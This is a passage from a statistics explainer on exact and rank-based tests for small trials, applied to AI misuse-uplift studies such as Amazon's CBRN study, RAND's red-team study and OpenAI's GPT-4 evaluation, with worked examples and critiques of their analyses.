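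Baas, Racah and colleagues (2025) give the newest detailed comparison in *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests*. They use a computer to choose which results count as significant, maximizing average power over all possible pairs of success rates while keeping the false-positive rate at or below alpha. They compared this test with two other unconditional exact tests and with Fisher's test, at a one-sided alpha of 0.025.

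| People per arm (control, treatment) | True success rates | Power of Fisher's test | Power of the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 1% and 51% | 60% | 80% |
| 10, 10 | 5% and 61% | 65% | 81% |
| 25, 25 | 20% and 58% | 74% | 81% |
| 50, 50 | 30% and 58% | 77% | 81% |
| 4, 16 | 1% and 71% | 47% | 82% |

Baas and colleagues picked these success rates so that their own test would have at least 80% power, which may make it look slightly better than it is. Averaged over all pairs of rates, the gain over Fisher's test is 9.8 percentage points with 10 people per arm, 4.7 with 25, 3.1 with 50 and 1.1 with 150. Most of the benefit comes from abandoning Fisher's test rather than from the new method itself. With 20 participants in total, the two older unconditional tests did exactly as well as the new one.

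Both of those older tests use an adjustment that Berger and Boos proposed in 1994. Barnard's test takes the maximum over every r from 0 to 1, including values that are wildly implausible given the data. Berger and Boos first calculate a very wide confidence interval for r, such as 99.9%, and take the maximum only within it. They then add 0.001 to the p-value to allow for the chance that the interval misses r. For 4 against 0, the interval includes one half, so the adjustment only raises the p-value from 0.0107 to 0.0117. It is more useful when the arms differ in size. Baas and colleagues found that it could then raise the power of the score-based test by up to 30 percentage points.

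Recommendations have been fairly stable. Lydersen, Fagerland and Laake (2009), in *Recommended tests for association in 2×2 tables*, argue that unconditional tests keep the type I error rate within alpha and generally have more power than Fisher's test in small and moderate samples. Fay and Hunsberger report that Lydersen and colleagues chose Boschloo's test, or an unconditional test that ranks possible results by the chi-squared statistic, and considered the mid-p value a good approximation to Boschloo's. The choice of test can determine whether a result is significant at the 5% level. In a trial of treatment for cardiac arrest that Lydersen and colleagues use as an example, 1 of 34 children given a high dose survived for 24 hours, against 7 of 34 given the standard dose. The two-sided p-value is 0.054 by Fisher's test, 0.030 by doubling the mid-p value and 0.024 by the uncorrected score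 test.

Fay and Hunsberger recommend Fisher's test when speed matters, an unconditional test when power matters, and the mid-p value when a guaranteed false-positive rate is not vital. Researchers have been slow to follow this advice. Baas and colleagues searched the ClinicalTrials.gov registry in July 2026 and found that Fisher's test still accounted for 25% to 30% of comparisons of this kind, about 2,300 analyses.

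Using the mid-p value does not guarantee that the false-positive rate stays at or below alpha, which matters most when a significant result triggers a decision under a rule that sets such a limit. Since the mid-p value is always at least half of Fisher's p-value, the false-positive rate for a given group of recruits can approach twice alpha but cannot exceed it. A result of 3 against 0 has a mid-p value of 0.042 and a Fisher p-value of 0.083, so an organization that withheld a model on this evidence could not claim a 5% limit for the people it tested. In an exploratory pilot before a larger trial, the extra power is probably worth the added risk of a false positive.

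Because there are gaps between the possible p-values, adding a participant can also reduce a trial's power. With four people per arm and a one-sided alpha of 0.025, Fisher's test is significant only if everyone in one arm succeeds and everyone in the other fails. Fay and Hunsberger point out that adding a fifth person to either arm leaves this as the only significant result and makes it less likely. Organizers should calculate the power for several neighbouring sizes before choosing one.

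### Pairs and strata

If the organizers paired people by skill and tossed a coin to decide who in each pair got the model, the test has to account for the pairing. The exact McNemar test sets aside pairs in which both people succeeded or both failed, because swapping their labels changes nothing. If the model has no effect, the person with the model in each remaining pair is equally likely to be the one who succeeded or the one who failed. If four of the five people with the model succeed and none of their partners do, four pairs count and the fifth is set aside because both people failed. The one-sided p-value is (1/2)⁴, or 0.063, compared with 0.024 without pairing. With so few people, pairing can lose more statistical power than it gains when the outcome is success or failure.

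The mid-p adjustment also works here and gives 0.031. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* recommends never reporting the exact conditional test, because it is highly conservative and has poor power. In one of the paper's medical examples, 2 of 21 patients had a condition at one measurement and 8 of the same 21 had it at the other. The two-sided p-value is 0.070 by the exact conditional test, 0.039 by mid-p and 0.035 by an exact unconditional test. The paper's advice seems too strong for a trial that assigns treatment within each pair by coin toss, because the exact conditional test is the only one of the three that matches that random assignment.

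Stratified trials randomize separately within groups, such as novices and experienced repairers. The exact Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test fixes the total number of successes in each group, applies the hypergeometric formula to each group, and adds up the AI arm's successes across groups. Suppose six of the ten people are novices and four are experienced, and each group is split evenly between the arms. Two novices and both experienced people in the AI arm succeed, and nobody in the other arm does. If AI has no effect, the probability of this result is 3/15 for the novices and 1/6 for the experienced people. No more extreme result is possible, so the one-sided p-value is the product, 1/30 or 0.033. An analyst who ignored the groups would wrongly get 0.024 again.

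### Intervals for the size of the effect

The usual measure of how much the model helped is the risk difference, which is the AI arm's success rate minus the other arm's. Here it is 80 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval, unlike a p-value, gives the range of effect sizes that the data do not rule out.

| Method | 95% interval for the difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wald | 45 to 115 |
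| Score | 22 to 96 |
| Exact unconditional | 11 to 99.5 |
| Melded, matching Fisher's test | 0.6 to 99.5 |

The Wald interval, which many textbooks teach first, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the estimate. It fails badly here because its upper limit is impossibly high and because, with no successes in the internet-only arm, it treats that arm's success rate as exactly zero, with no uncertainty.

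To calculate a 95% score interval, the analyst tests every possible difference d between the two success rates. For each d, the analyst finds the pair of rates that best fits the data while differing by d, calculates the standard error from those rates, and includes d in the interval if it is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed difference. The limits always stay between −1 and 1, but they still rely on a normal approximation.

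An exact unconditional interval uses true probabilities instead of the curve. It excludes a difference d if, for every pair of success rates that far apart, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one is 2.5% or less. The 11 in the table comes from ranking results by their difference in success rates. Fay and Hunsberger say that Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011) recommend an exact unconditional interval for small samples, with results ranked by the score statistic.

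The melded interval combines separate exact confidence limits for each arm. Fay and Hunsberger favour it with Fisher's test because it excludes zero exactly when the one-sided Fisher p-value is 0.025 or less. The p-value of 0.024 is just below that threshold, so the lower limit is just above zero. Extensive calculations suggest that the interval's coverage is at least 95%, but nobody has proved it.

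The risk ratio, one success rate divided by the other, is awkward when the internet-only arm has no successes. The estimate is infinite and the interval has no upper limit. The score method gives a lower limit of 1.6 and the melded method 1.01. The ratio also depends on whether the analyst counts successes or failures. The AI arm's success rate is infinitely many times the other arm's, but the other arm's failure rate is only five times the AI arm's. In Fay and Hunsberger's example from a trial of an antibiotic against a parasite, the drug looks 6 times better than no treatment by the ratio of cures and 29 times better by the ratio of failures. For tasks that almost nobody can do without help, the risk difference is usually the safer measure to report.

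An interval and a test can disagree when they come from different methods. In the original clock trial, with 4 successes against 1, the Wald interval runs from 10 to 110 points and excludes zero, yet Fisher's two-sided p-value is 0.21. Fay and Hunsberger found a similar mismatch in the defaults of standard R and SAS functions, which calculate the two-sided Fisher p-value by adding the probabilities of unlikely results but obtain the interval from two one-sided tests.

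Even a confidence interval derived from the same test can conflict with the test's p-value. For 7 successes out of 262 against 30 out of 494, the two-sided Fisher p-value is 0.04996, so the test rejects an odds ratio of 1 (no effect) at the 5% level. (The odds are successes divided by failures.) But the test does not reject odds ratios from 0.177 to 0.993 or from 1.006 to 1.014, and a single interval that covers both ranges has to include 1.

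Halving a two-sided p-value does not always give a valid one-sided p-value. For 5 out of 9 against 7 out of 7, one exact two-sided method gives a p-value of 0.0496 and an interval that barely excludes zero. An analyst still cannot claim at the 0.025 level that the second group did better, because the method does not divide its errors equally between the two directions. Fay and Hunsberger therefore recommend central intervals, which allow at most a 2.5% error on each side, together with one-sided p-values from the same method. For 4 out of 5 against 0 out of 5, following this advice with Fisher's test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.024 and a difference of 80 percentage points, with an interval from 0.6 to 99.5.

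## Comparing ordinal expert ratings

Suppose a clockmaker rates the repair logs of another ten people from 1 to 9. The five people in the internet-only arm get 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, and the five in the AI arm get 4, 5, 6, 6 and 8. The Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test uses only the order of these ratings, so the steps between them need not be equal. It is also called the "rank-sum test" or the "Mann-Whitney U test" because Wilcoxon published one version in 1945 and Mann and Whitney published an equivalent one in 1947.

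### Counting wins

Mann and Whitney's version compares every member of the AI arm with every member of the internet-only arm, which makes 25 pairs here. The AI arm gets one point for each pair in which its member has the higher rating and half a point for each tie. The AI-arm member rated 4 beats three people, ties with one and loses to one, for 3.5 points. The one rated 5 gets 4.5 points, and the other three get 5 each. The total, U, is 23. Dividing by 25 gives 0.92, which estimates the probability of superiority, the chance that a random member of the AI arm outscores a random member of the internet-only arm, counting ties as half. That probability would be 0.5 if the model made no difference.

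Wilcoxon's version ranks all ten ratings from lowest to highest. Tied ratings each get the average of the places they occupy, called a midrank, so the two 3s in second and third place get 2.5 each. The AI arm's ranks are 4.5, 6.5, 8.5, 8.5 and 10, which add up to 38. Subtracting 15, the lowest possible sum for five people, gives a U of 23 again.

The exact p-value comes from reshuffling the arm labels, as in any randomization test. One of the 252 assignments gives the AI arm the five highest ratings (8, 6, 6, 5 and 5) and a rank sum of 40. Four others swap one of those 5s for a 4, which gives a rank sum of 38. No other assignment reaches 38, so the one-sided p-value is 5/252, or 0.020.

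In larger trials, software usually takes the p-value from a normal curve:

z = (U − n₁n₂/2) / √(n₁n₂S²/N)

Here N is the total number of people and S² is the variance of all N midranks, which is smaller when there are ties. For the ten logs, S² is 8.94 and z is 2.22, which gives a p-value of 0.013. A continuity correction moves U half a point towards its expected value and raises the p-value to 0.017. Half a point is too little for these ratings, because the possible values of U on either side of 23 are 21 and 25. Moving U by a whole point gives 0.022, which is much closer to the exact p-value.

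Expert ratings produce many ties, which statistics programs handle differently. The blog post *Assumptions and testing* (2015) describes a 1999 comparison in which 11 packages did not always agree on this test, mainly because of ties. In the comparison's example, 19 of the 24 observations were identical. Researchers reporting a small trial should therefore name the software they used and say whether the p-value is exact.

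If a trial uses several scenarios, the analyst can rank people or teams within each one. In RAND's red-team study, the internet-only cell beat both AI cells in two scenarios, one AI cell in a third and neither in the fourth, so the AI cells won three of the eight pairs. The AI cells would win at least three pairs in 66 of the 81 possible assignments, which gives a one-sided p-value for uplift of 0.81. The randomization test on the average scores gave a p-value of 0.69.

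### Medians, means and unequal spreads

The p-value of 0.020 is exact for the null hypothesis that the model changed nobody's rating, but people often draw broader conclusions from it. Fay and Proschan (2010), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney or t-test?*, note that the same decision rule and p-value can correspond to many different sets of assumptions. Drawing on their work, Karch (2021), in *Psychologists should use Brunner-Munzel's instead of Mann-Whitney's U test*, separates three null hypotheses: the two distributions are identical, their medians are equal, or neither group tends to outscore the other. For independent observations, the Mann-Whitney test is valid for the first without further assumptions. It is valid for either of the others only if the distributions must be identical whenever that hypothesis is true.

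Textbooks and tutorials often present the rank-sum test as a test of medians. *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research*, for example, describes it as examining differences between medians. Karch gives an example where this interpretation fails. In a control group, 40% of patients show no improvement and 60% show slight improvement. In the treatment group, 60% show slight improvement and 40% lose all their symptoms. The median is "slight improvement" in both groups, yet a random treated patient does better than a random control patient 64% of the time and never does worse. A rank-sum test would rightly detect this difference. Karch also simulated two differently shaped distributions with the same median, and the test rejected more often as the samples grew, eventually nearly every time.

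The Mann-Whitney test compares ranks, not means, so the arm with the higher mean can have the lower ranks overall. Suppose the internet-only arm gets ratings of 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5, and the AI arm gets 2, 2, 3, 4 and 9. The AI arm has the higher mean, 4.0 against 3.8, but its probability of superiority is only 0.36. Replacing the 9 with a 6 would not change that probability, because either rating beats all five in the internet-only arm. This resistance to outliers is usually useful, but in a misuse trial the outlier may be the person the organizers most need to know about, so they should report every rating alongside the test result.

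Unequal spreads cause a different problem, because the test's standard error assumes identical distributions. According to *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, a difference in spread can produce a small p-value even when the means and medians are equal. When Karch simulated normal scores with equal means, variances of 1 and 4, and one group twice the size of the other, the false-positive rate stayed near 9% however large the samples were. Nowak, Pauly and Brunner (2022), in *The nonparametric Behrens-Fisher problem in small samples*, found that the test gives too many false positives when the larger group has the less variable scores, and too few when it has the more variable ones. With Karch's variances and group sizes, the large-sample rates for these two cases work out at 8.7% and 3.3%. With equally sized groups the rate is 5.9%, so using arms of equal size removes most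 of the problem here too.

When several models are compared in pairs, the probabilities of superiority can form a cycle. *Revisiting the Brunner-Munzel test from the viewpoint of local linear approximation* (Oku, 2026) gives an example with three groups, whose scores are 1, 6 and 8; 2, 4 and 9; and 3, 5 and 7. A random score from the second group has a 5/9 probability of exceeding one from the first, and the same is true of the third group against the second and the first against the third. Pairwise rank comparisons therefore cannot always establish which of three models gives the most uplift.

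### The Brunner-Munzel test

The Brunner-Munzel test, published in 2000, lets each arm have its own spread, much as Welch's t-test does for means. For each person, the analyst counts how many members of the other arm have a lower rating, with ties as half. In the AI arm these counts are 3.5, 4.5, 5, 5 and 5, and in the internet-only arm they are 0, 0, 0, 0.5 and 1.5. If s₁² and s₂² are the variances of the counts in the two arms and θ is the estimated probability of superiority, the statistic is

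W = (θ − 0.5) / √(s₁²/(n₁n₂²) + s₂²/(n₁²n₂))

Both variances are 0.425 here, so W is 5.09. The standard version of the test compares W with a t distribution with 8 degrees of freedom, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.0005, roughly 40 times smaller than the exact rank-sum p-value for the same ratings. With only five people per arm and most of the counts at their limits of 0 or 5, the variance estimates are far too unreliable for the t distribution to describe W. Nowak and colleagues compared several alternatives, and the combination that best kept to the intended false-positive rate in their simulations still gives a p-value of 0.005 here.

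In 2007 Neubert and Brunner proposed a permutation version for small samples, a randomization test that uses W as its statistic. For the ten logs, the same five assignments have a W at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value is again 0.020. The formula printed in *A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens-Fisher Problem with Compatible Confidence Intervals* (Schüürhuis, Konietschke and Brunner, 2025) counts only reshuffles with a strictly larger W, which would give 1/252, or 0.004. Nowak and colleagues also count ties, which is the safe rule in a trial this small.

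Karch recommends Brunner-Munzel as the default for ordinal data. In Karch's simulations, its false-positive rate never exceeded 6% at an alpha of 5%, while the rank-sum test's rate was below 4% or above 6% in about 16% of conditions. The rank-sum test's rate ranged from 3.2% to 10.2% even with 150 people in the first group. Where both tests were valid, their power differed by 1.4 percentage points on average. Brunner-Munzel had slightly more power for symmetric distributions, by up to 4 points, and the rank-sum test had more for most skewed ones, by up to 10 points.

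The case for Brunner-Munzel over the rank-sum test is strong in psychology, where researchers often compare existing groups that differ in many ways. It is weaker for a small randomized trial with equal arms, where the exact rank-sum test already guarantees the false-positive rate under the hypothesis that the treatment affects no one. Brunner-Munzel is more useful when the arms are unequal in size or the organizers want to claim that one arm tends to score higher. Karch and Oku both favour the permutation version when either group has fewer than ten people. In Oku's simulations of small samples, the standard version tended to give too many false positives. The permutation version was conservative in two of the three cases and closer to the intended rate than the standard version in the third.

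The Brunner-Munzel statistic W is undefined when the groups separate completely. If every AI-arm rating is higher than every internet-only rating, each person in the AI arm outscores all five people in the internet-only arm, and each person in the internet-only arm outscores nobody in the AI arm. Both variances are then zero, which also makes the studentized difference in means undefined. Oku describes a fix that substitutes small positive variances. With five people per arm, this gives a W of 8.8 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.00001 from the t distribution, although no exact test could give a p-value below 1/252. The permutation version needs a rule for separated groups even when the actual groups overlap, because one of the reshuffles may separate them. In the example above, the groups separate when the five highest ratings are assigned to the AI arm.

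The usual confidence interval has a similar weakness. For the ten logs, the 95% Brunner-Munzel interval for the probability of superiority runs from 0.73 to 1.11, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Calculating the interval on the log-odds scale and converting it back gives 0.56 to 0.99. Schüürhuis and colleagues propose a new test, C², whose intervals always stay between 0 and 1 and agree with the test's result. Oku reports that Schüürhuis and colleagues advise against using C² when either group has fewer than 15 people, which rules it out for many red-team trials.

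### Treating ratings as numbers

Many analysts simply compare average ratings. The AI arm averages 5.8 and the internet-only arm 3.4, and Welch's t is 2.87. Its degrees of freedom come from a formula that *Hypothesis testing for two population means* (2018) gives as

ν = (s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)² / (s₁⁴/(n₁²(n₁ − 1)) + s₂⁴/(n₂²(n₂ − 1)))

where s₁² and s₂² are now the variances of the ratings. This comes to 7.5 here.

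| Test on the same ten ratings | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Rank-sum, exact | 0.020 |
| Difference in means, exact | 0.020 |
| Brunner-Munzel, permutation version | 0.020 |
| Rank-sum, normal curve | 0.013 |
| Welch's t-test | 0.011 |
| Brunner-Munzel, t distribution | 0.0005 |

All three exact methods agree, and the approximations all give smaller p-values. Ranks and means agree here because only five assignments give the AI arm ratings at least as high as the actual ones when both sets are sorted and compared place by place. Every other assignment gives a lower total under any numbering that keeps the order of the ratings. In the first clock trial, ranks and means differ slightly, with an exact rank-sum p-value of 7/252, or 0.028, compared with 0.036 for means. Replacing a 7 with a 5 in the best possible set of ratings for the AI arm lowers the total by two points, as does replacing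 a 6 with a 4. But the first change lowers the rank sum by 3.5, and the second lowers it by 3.

The main objection to averaging is that the numbers on an ordinal scale are partly arbitrary. Karch imagines a therapy trial with 10,000 people per group and four levels of improvement. From the lowest level to the highest, the control group splits 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%, and the treatment group splits 15%, 35%, 35% and 15%. With the levels numbered 1 to 4, the means are equal and Welch's test gives a p-value above 0.999. If the lowest level is numbered 0 instead, the patients' outcomes stay the same, but the p-value falls to 0.005 in favour of the treatment. The rank-sum test gives a p-value above 0.999 with either numbering.

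Liddell and Kruschke argued in 2018 that treating ordinal ratings as numbers can produce false positives, missed effects and even reversed effects. As an example of a reversal, suppose a clockmaker judges quality on a continuous scale, but the form rounds each judgement to a whole number from 1 to 5, recording anything lower as 1 and anything higher as 5. The judgements are normally distributed in each arm, with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 1 in the internet-only arm, and a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3 in the AI arm. The AI arm does better on average, but its mean rating on the form is 3.9, against 4.3 for the internet-only arm, because its scores vary more and the form limits high scores much more than low ones. Comparing ranks doesn't fix this, since the AI arm's probability of superiority is 0.56 for the original judgements but 0.48 for the ratings on the form.

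In simulations, though, the t-test generally performs well on coarse scales. *Parametric methods outperformed non-parametric methods in comparisons of discrete numerical variables* compared two t-tests, the rank-sum test and the Brunner-Munzel test on scales with three to six values and groups of 10 to 100, and found that the t-tests performed better. Its scales were genuinely numerical, with values such as 0, 1 and 2, so the result shows that coarseness does little harm to the t-test but does not address Karch's objection about arbitrary numbering.

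Power is a weak reason to choose either approach. For normally distributed scores in large samples, the rank-sum test needs only about 105 people to match a t-test on 100, although the methodologists whose dispute the University of Virginia Library describes seem to agree that parametric tests have a meaningful power advantage when their assumptions hold. The meaning of the scale is a better guide. If a rubric awards one point for each correct step, the average has a clear meaning and an exact test of means is reasonable. If the rating is an overall impression, the rank-sum test requires fewer assumptions about the scale.

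A proportional-odds model keeps the order of the ratings and also allows the analyst to adjust for differences such as scenario or prior skill. It assumes that AI access multiplies the odds of reaching every point on the scale by the same factor:

log odds(rating ≥ k) = aₖ + b × (1 for the AI arm, 0 for the internet-only arm)

The factor is eᵇ. Without adjustment for other variables, one standard test of whether b is zero is essentially the rank-sum test, so the model adds little evidence in a simple two-arm comparison. But it can estimate the chance of reaching any rating in each arm. To do so, it needs a separate aₖ for each step between the ratings that occur, which makes six parameters for the ten logs. If the two arms' ratings don't overlap at all, the estimate of b is infinite. The factor may also differ along the scale, for example if an AI model improves hopeless repairs but not competent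 ones, and a handful of people per arm is realistically too few to check this.

### What a threshold throws away

The next table turns the ratings of the ten logs into passes and failures at each possible threshold.

| Rating needed to pass | AI arm | Internet-only arm | One-sided Fisher p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.10 |
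| 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.083 |
| 7 or 8 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.50 |

Testing the ratings directly gives a p-value of 0.020, but Fisher's test gives at least 0.08 at every threshold. Barnard's test would give 0.031 with a threshold of 4 or 6, so part of the increase comes from using Fisher's test and the rest from splitting the ratings at a threshold.

Splitting scores at a threshold loses information even in large samples. If scores follow a normal curve and the model shifts them slightly, a split at the median keeps 2/π, or 64%, of the information about the shift, so a trial needs about 157 people to match 100 people with full scores. If only a tenth of participants reach the threshold, it needs about 292. The second case is more realistic because misuse thresholds are often deliberately high.

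A threshold can still be the right thing to report. If experts have good reason to think that plans rated below 6 fail and plans rated above it work, the share rated above 6 is what matters to a developer. The organizers can report that share with its interval and base the test of uplift on the full ratings, provided they name the test in advance.

### Ratings before and after

In a crossover design, each participant has two ratings. Suppose six people write a repair plan without a model and then revise it with one. Their ratings go from 3 to 6, 4 to 5, 4 to 6, 5 to 5, 5 to 4 and 6 to 8, so the changes are +3, +1, +2, 0, −1 and +2.

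The Wilcoxon signed-rank test usually drops the zero and ranks the other changes by size, ignoring their signs. The two changes of one point each get a midrank of 1.5, the two changes of two points each get 3.5, and the change of three points gets 5. The ranks of the positive changes add up to 13.5 out of 15. If each change were equally likely to be positive or negative, all 32 patterns of signs would be equally likely. Three of them give a sum of at least 13.5, so the one-sided p-value is 3/32, or 0.094. With five non-zero changes, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.063. Accordingly, the test never rejected at 0.05 in simulations with five observations in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (Urbano, 2026).

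This test requires a stronger assumption about the rating scale than the rank-sum test does. To rank the changes, the analyst has to assume that a rise from 3 to 5 is the same size as a rise from 6 to 8. Of the 25 statistics textbooks Urbano reviewed, one draws the logical conclusion that the original ratings must have equal steps. A sign test avoids this assumption by counting only how many ratings rose and how many fell. With four rises and one fall, its one-sided p-value is 6/32, or 0.19.

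The signed-rank test also assumes that the changes would be spread symmetrically around zero if there were no effect. Randomizing the order within each pair guarantees this when the model affects nobody. A before-and-after comparison isn't randomized, because the unassisted version always comes first. Urbano simulated skewed changes with an average of zero and tested them at an alpha of 5%.

| Number of changes | Rejections by t-test | Rejections by signed-rank test |
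|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.4% | 0% |
| 50 | 5.6% | 11.7% |
| 500 | 5.2% | 62.9% |
| 5,000 | 5.0% | 100% |

For symmetric distributions, including one with only a few possible values, both tests stayed close to 5% in samples of 50 or more. Urbano studies search engines and concludes that the field should abandon the test. Revised plans could easily produce the same kind of skew, with many small improvements and a few large ones, so an analyst who cares about the average change should at least also report a t-test.

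### Amazon's threshold study

Gupta and colleagues used the rank-sum and signed-rank tests in Amazon's CBRN study, which is large for this field. They invited more than 7,000 people, and over 2,000 registered. They describe the final sample both as 527 participants and as 527 red teams, but the group sizes in their results table add up to 531.

| Domain | Crossover group | Control group | Treatment group | Material uplift |
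|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 45 | 47 | 45 | No |
| Biological | 45 | 45 | 49 | No |
| Radiological | 43 | 42 | 35 | Yes |
| Nuclear | 45 | 44 | 46 | No |

The analysts averaged the experts' blind scores for each plan. They used the rank-sum test to compare the treatment group's plans with all first-day plans written without the model, and the signed-rank test to compare the crossover group's plans before and after revision. A domain showed "material uplift" if at least one measure improved in both comparisons by at least 10% of the scale (one point on an 11-point scale), with both differences significant at 5% after a Bonferroni correction. This correction makes each test stricter as the number of tests increases.

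Only the radiological domain met this standard. In the chemical domain, revised plans improved on operational measures but not on technical ones. Amazon then added training data and content filters to address the problem, and Gupta and colleagues report that the changed model no longer exceeded the thresholds. They mark significant differences on a chart without giving p-values. For the radiological domain, their text describes only the gain in plans written from scratch, so only the table supports the claim that both comparisons passed.

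Requiring a minimum gain is a good idea in a study this size, because a large sample can make a trivial difference significant. But the 10% rule applies to the observed gain. If the true gain is exactly 10% of the scale, the observed gain will fall below 10% about half the time. If both comparisons have a true gain of exactly 10% and their errors are independent, a given measure will pass only about a quarter of the time, even with no significance test. Allowing any one of many measures to pass makes an overall pass more likely. The rank-sum test also does not test the difference in means that the 10% rule uses.

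The unequal group sizes are another concern. In the radiological domain, the rank-sum test compared 35 plans with 85. If AI access doubled the standard deviation of normally distributed scores without changing their average, a test with a two-sided alpha of 0.001 (0.1%) would wrongly find that one group tends to score higher about 0.5% of the time. A Bonferroni correction can require an alpha that small for each test. Gupta and colleagues do not report the spread of scores in each group, so the size of this problem is unknown. The standard Brunner-Munzel test would not be an ideal replacement, because Schüürhuis and colleagues show that it also gives too many false positives at very small alphas. With at least 35 plans per group, its permutation version or the C² test would suit the comparison better.

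The method of randomization is also unclear. Gupta and colleagues call the study a randomized trial, but when describing the assignment, they mention only an attempt to give the groups similar experience with language models.

For one of the study's supporting criteria, experts rated the model's instruction on a four-point scale, and a domain passed if at least 10% of the ratings were "expert-level" or higher. All four domains passed, with 19% to 69% of ratings at that level, even though three had no material uplift. The criterion may describe the model's ability, but it cannot measure uplift because the study did not apply it to a comparison group of plans written without the model.

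The most serious flaw is still that no group revised its plans without the model. The original plans received six hours of work in the first session, and the revised plans received four more in the second.

The experts' estimates give some reason to suspect that time mattered. Operational experts put the average chance of successful delivery at 28% for revised chemical plans and 17% for plans written with the model in one session. Their estimates were 29% and 21% in the biological domain and 28% and 21% in the radiological one, with no difference in the nuclear domain. People had the model's help with both sets of plans, but they had four more hours for the revised ones. Technical experts saw no such advantage, and in the radiological domain they rated the revised plans much lower, at 17% against 28%. Extra time may therefore have improved the operational parts of the plans more than the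 science, although starting from their own drafts could also have changed how people used the model.

Extra time alone could not have produced the radiological finding, because the finding also required passing the comparison of plans written from scratch, in which every group had six hours. Extra time could have made the revision requirement easier to meet, so requiring both may have been less strict than it looks. It could also explain the chemical domain's operational gain. Amazon could have tested this by inviting the control group back to revise its plans for four hours with only a search engine, then using a rank-sum test to compare its changes with those of the group that revised with the model.

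## Several raters, repeated tasks and teams

A trial's sample size is the number of units randomized, however many ratings or answers each unit produces. RAND's red-team study therefore has twelve observations, despite its eight adjudicators and three-person teams.

Treating one person's repeated tasks as independent can make a small trial look conclusive. Suppose eight people each get five stopped clocks. The four people in the AI arm repair 5, 5, 4 and 1 of them, and the four in the internet-only arm repair 4, 2, 1 and 0. An analyst who pools the clocks compares 15 of 20 with 7 of 20, and Fisher's test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.012. But the organizers assigned people to arms, so one skilled repairer can add five successes to either arm. There are 70 ways to pick four of the eight people for the AI arm, and that arm repairs at least 15 clocks in nine of them, so the correct p-value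 is 9/70, or 0.13.

### The design effect

Suppose every answer has variance σ², and any two answers by the same person have correlation ρ. The average of one person's m answers then has variance

(1/m²) × (mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²) = (σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The first term in the second bracket comes from the m answers themselves. The second comes from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of answers, each of which adds a covariance of ρσ². If m different people had given one answer each, the variance of the average would be σ²/m. The ratio of the two variances is the design effect:

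1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would carry the same information. If 25 people do five tasks each and the correlation between answers from the same person is 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so their 125 answers carry as much information as about 57 independent ones. The extra tasks still help, since one task each would give only 25 independent answers. But the equivalent number can't exceed 25/0.3, or about 83, no matter how many tasks each person does.

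Treating the 125 answers in each arm as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of about 1.5 (the square root of 2.2). A two-sided test at the 0.05 level then gives a false positive about 19% of the time.

The same formula applies to teams. If a trial randomizes 12 teams of three and scores each member separately, and teammates' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the 36 scores carry as much information as scores from 18 independent people.

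### Marcus's coin argument

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, criticized OpenAI's reading of its GPT-4 study by comparing the results on its five tasks to coin tosses. The study had 25 experts in each arm, and every expert did the same five tasks. On each task, more experts in the AI arm than in the internet-only arm scored at least 8 out of 10. Five coins have a 1 in 32 chance of all landing tails, so Marcus concluded that the result was significant "even by that crude measure".

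The figure of 1 in 32 is right only if results on the five tasks are independent. They probably aren't, because the same 50 people did all five, and an expert who is thorough on one task is probably thorough on the others. If randomization puts more of the thorough people in the AI arm, that arm will tend to lead on every task. The next table gives the chance that the AI arm leads on all five tasks when the model has no effect, assuming normally distributed scores and the same correlation between every pair of tasks.

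| Correlation between tasks | Chance that all five favour the AI arm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% (1 in 32) |
| 0.1 | 5.3% |
| 0.3 | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 16.7% (1 in 6) |
| 1 | 50% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the chance above 5%. (Because the number of people who pass a threshold can tie, a clean sweep is somewhat rarer than the table suggests.) The argument also covers only one direction and only the experts, whom Marcus singled out after seeing the results.

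Marcus briefly mentions a better version of the argument. OpenAI made five comparisons of accuracy among experts, one for each task, and the same five among students. Nine of the ten went the same way. Experts and students were different people, so the two sets of results are independent. If all ten comparisons were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least nine going in the predicted direction would be 11/1024, or 1.1%. With a correlation of 0.3 within each group, it is 4.8%. This is some evidence of uplift, though much weaker than if all ten comparisons were independent.

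If the individual scores are available, the analyst doesn't need to guess the correlation. The analyst can reshuffle the experts between the arms, keeping each person's five answers together, and count how often the AI arm leads on all five tasks. Marcus also suggests collapsing the accuracy measures and running a single t-test. That is sound if each expert's answers are averaged, giving 50 scores, but not if all 250 answers are pooled.

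### Ways to analyse repeated answers

The simplest remedy is to give each unit one summary score, such as the number of clocks repaired, and run an exact test on those scores. If people did different numbers of tasks, the analyst can use averages. Averages over fewer tasks are noisier, so this loses some power, but the test remains exact. If people did different tasks, the analyst can first subtract each task's mean across both arms, so that nobody scores higher just for having drawn easy tasks.

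Some questions can't be answered with one score per person, such as how many tasks the AI arm leads on or whether its advantage grows over time. For these, an analyst can permute by person, moving each person's complete set of answers between the arms and recomputing the statistic each time. With eight people, the smallest possible p-value is still 1/70, whether each person does one task or fifty.

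Many researchers prefer a mixed model, which describes all the answers at once:

answer = a + b × (1 for the AI arm, 0 for the internet-only arm) + person effect + error

A mixed model includes a random effect for each person, which all of that person's answers share. The variance of this effect determines the correlation between those answers. The model can include a similar effect for each question, and it handles missing answers and unequal numbers of tasks. It is often the best choice in a trial with dozens of people per arm.

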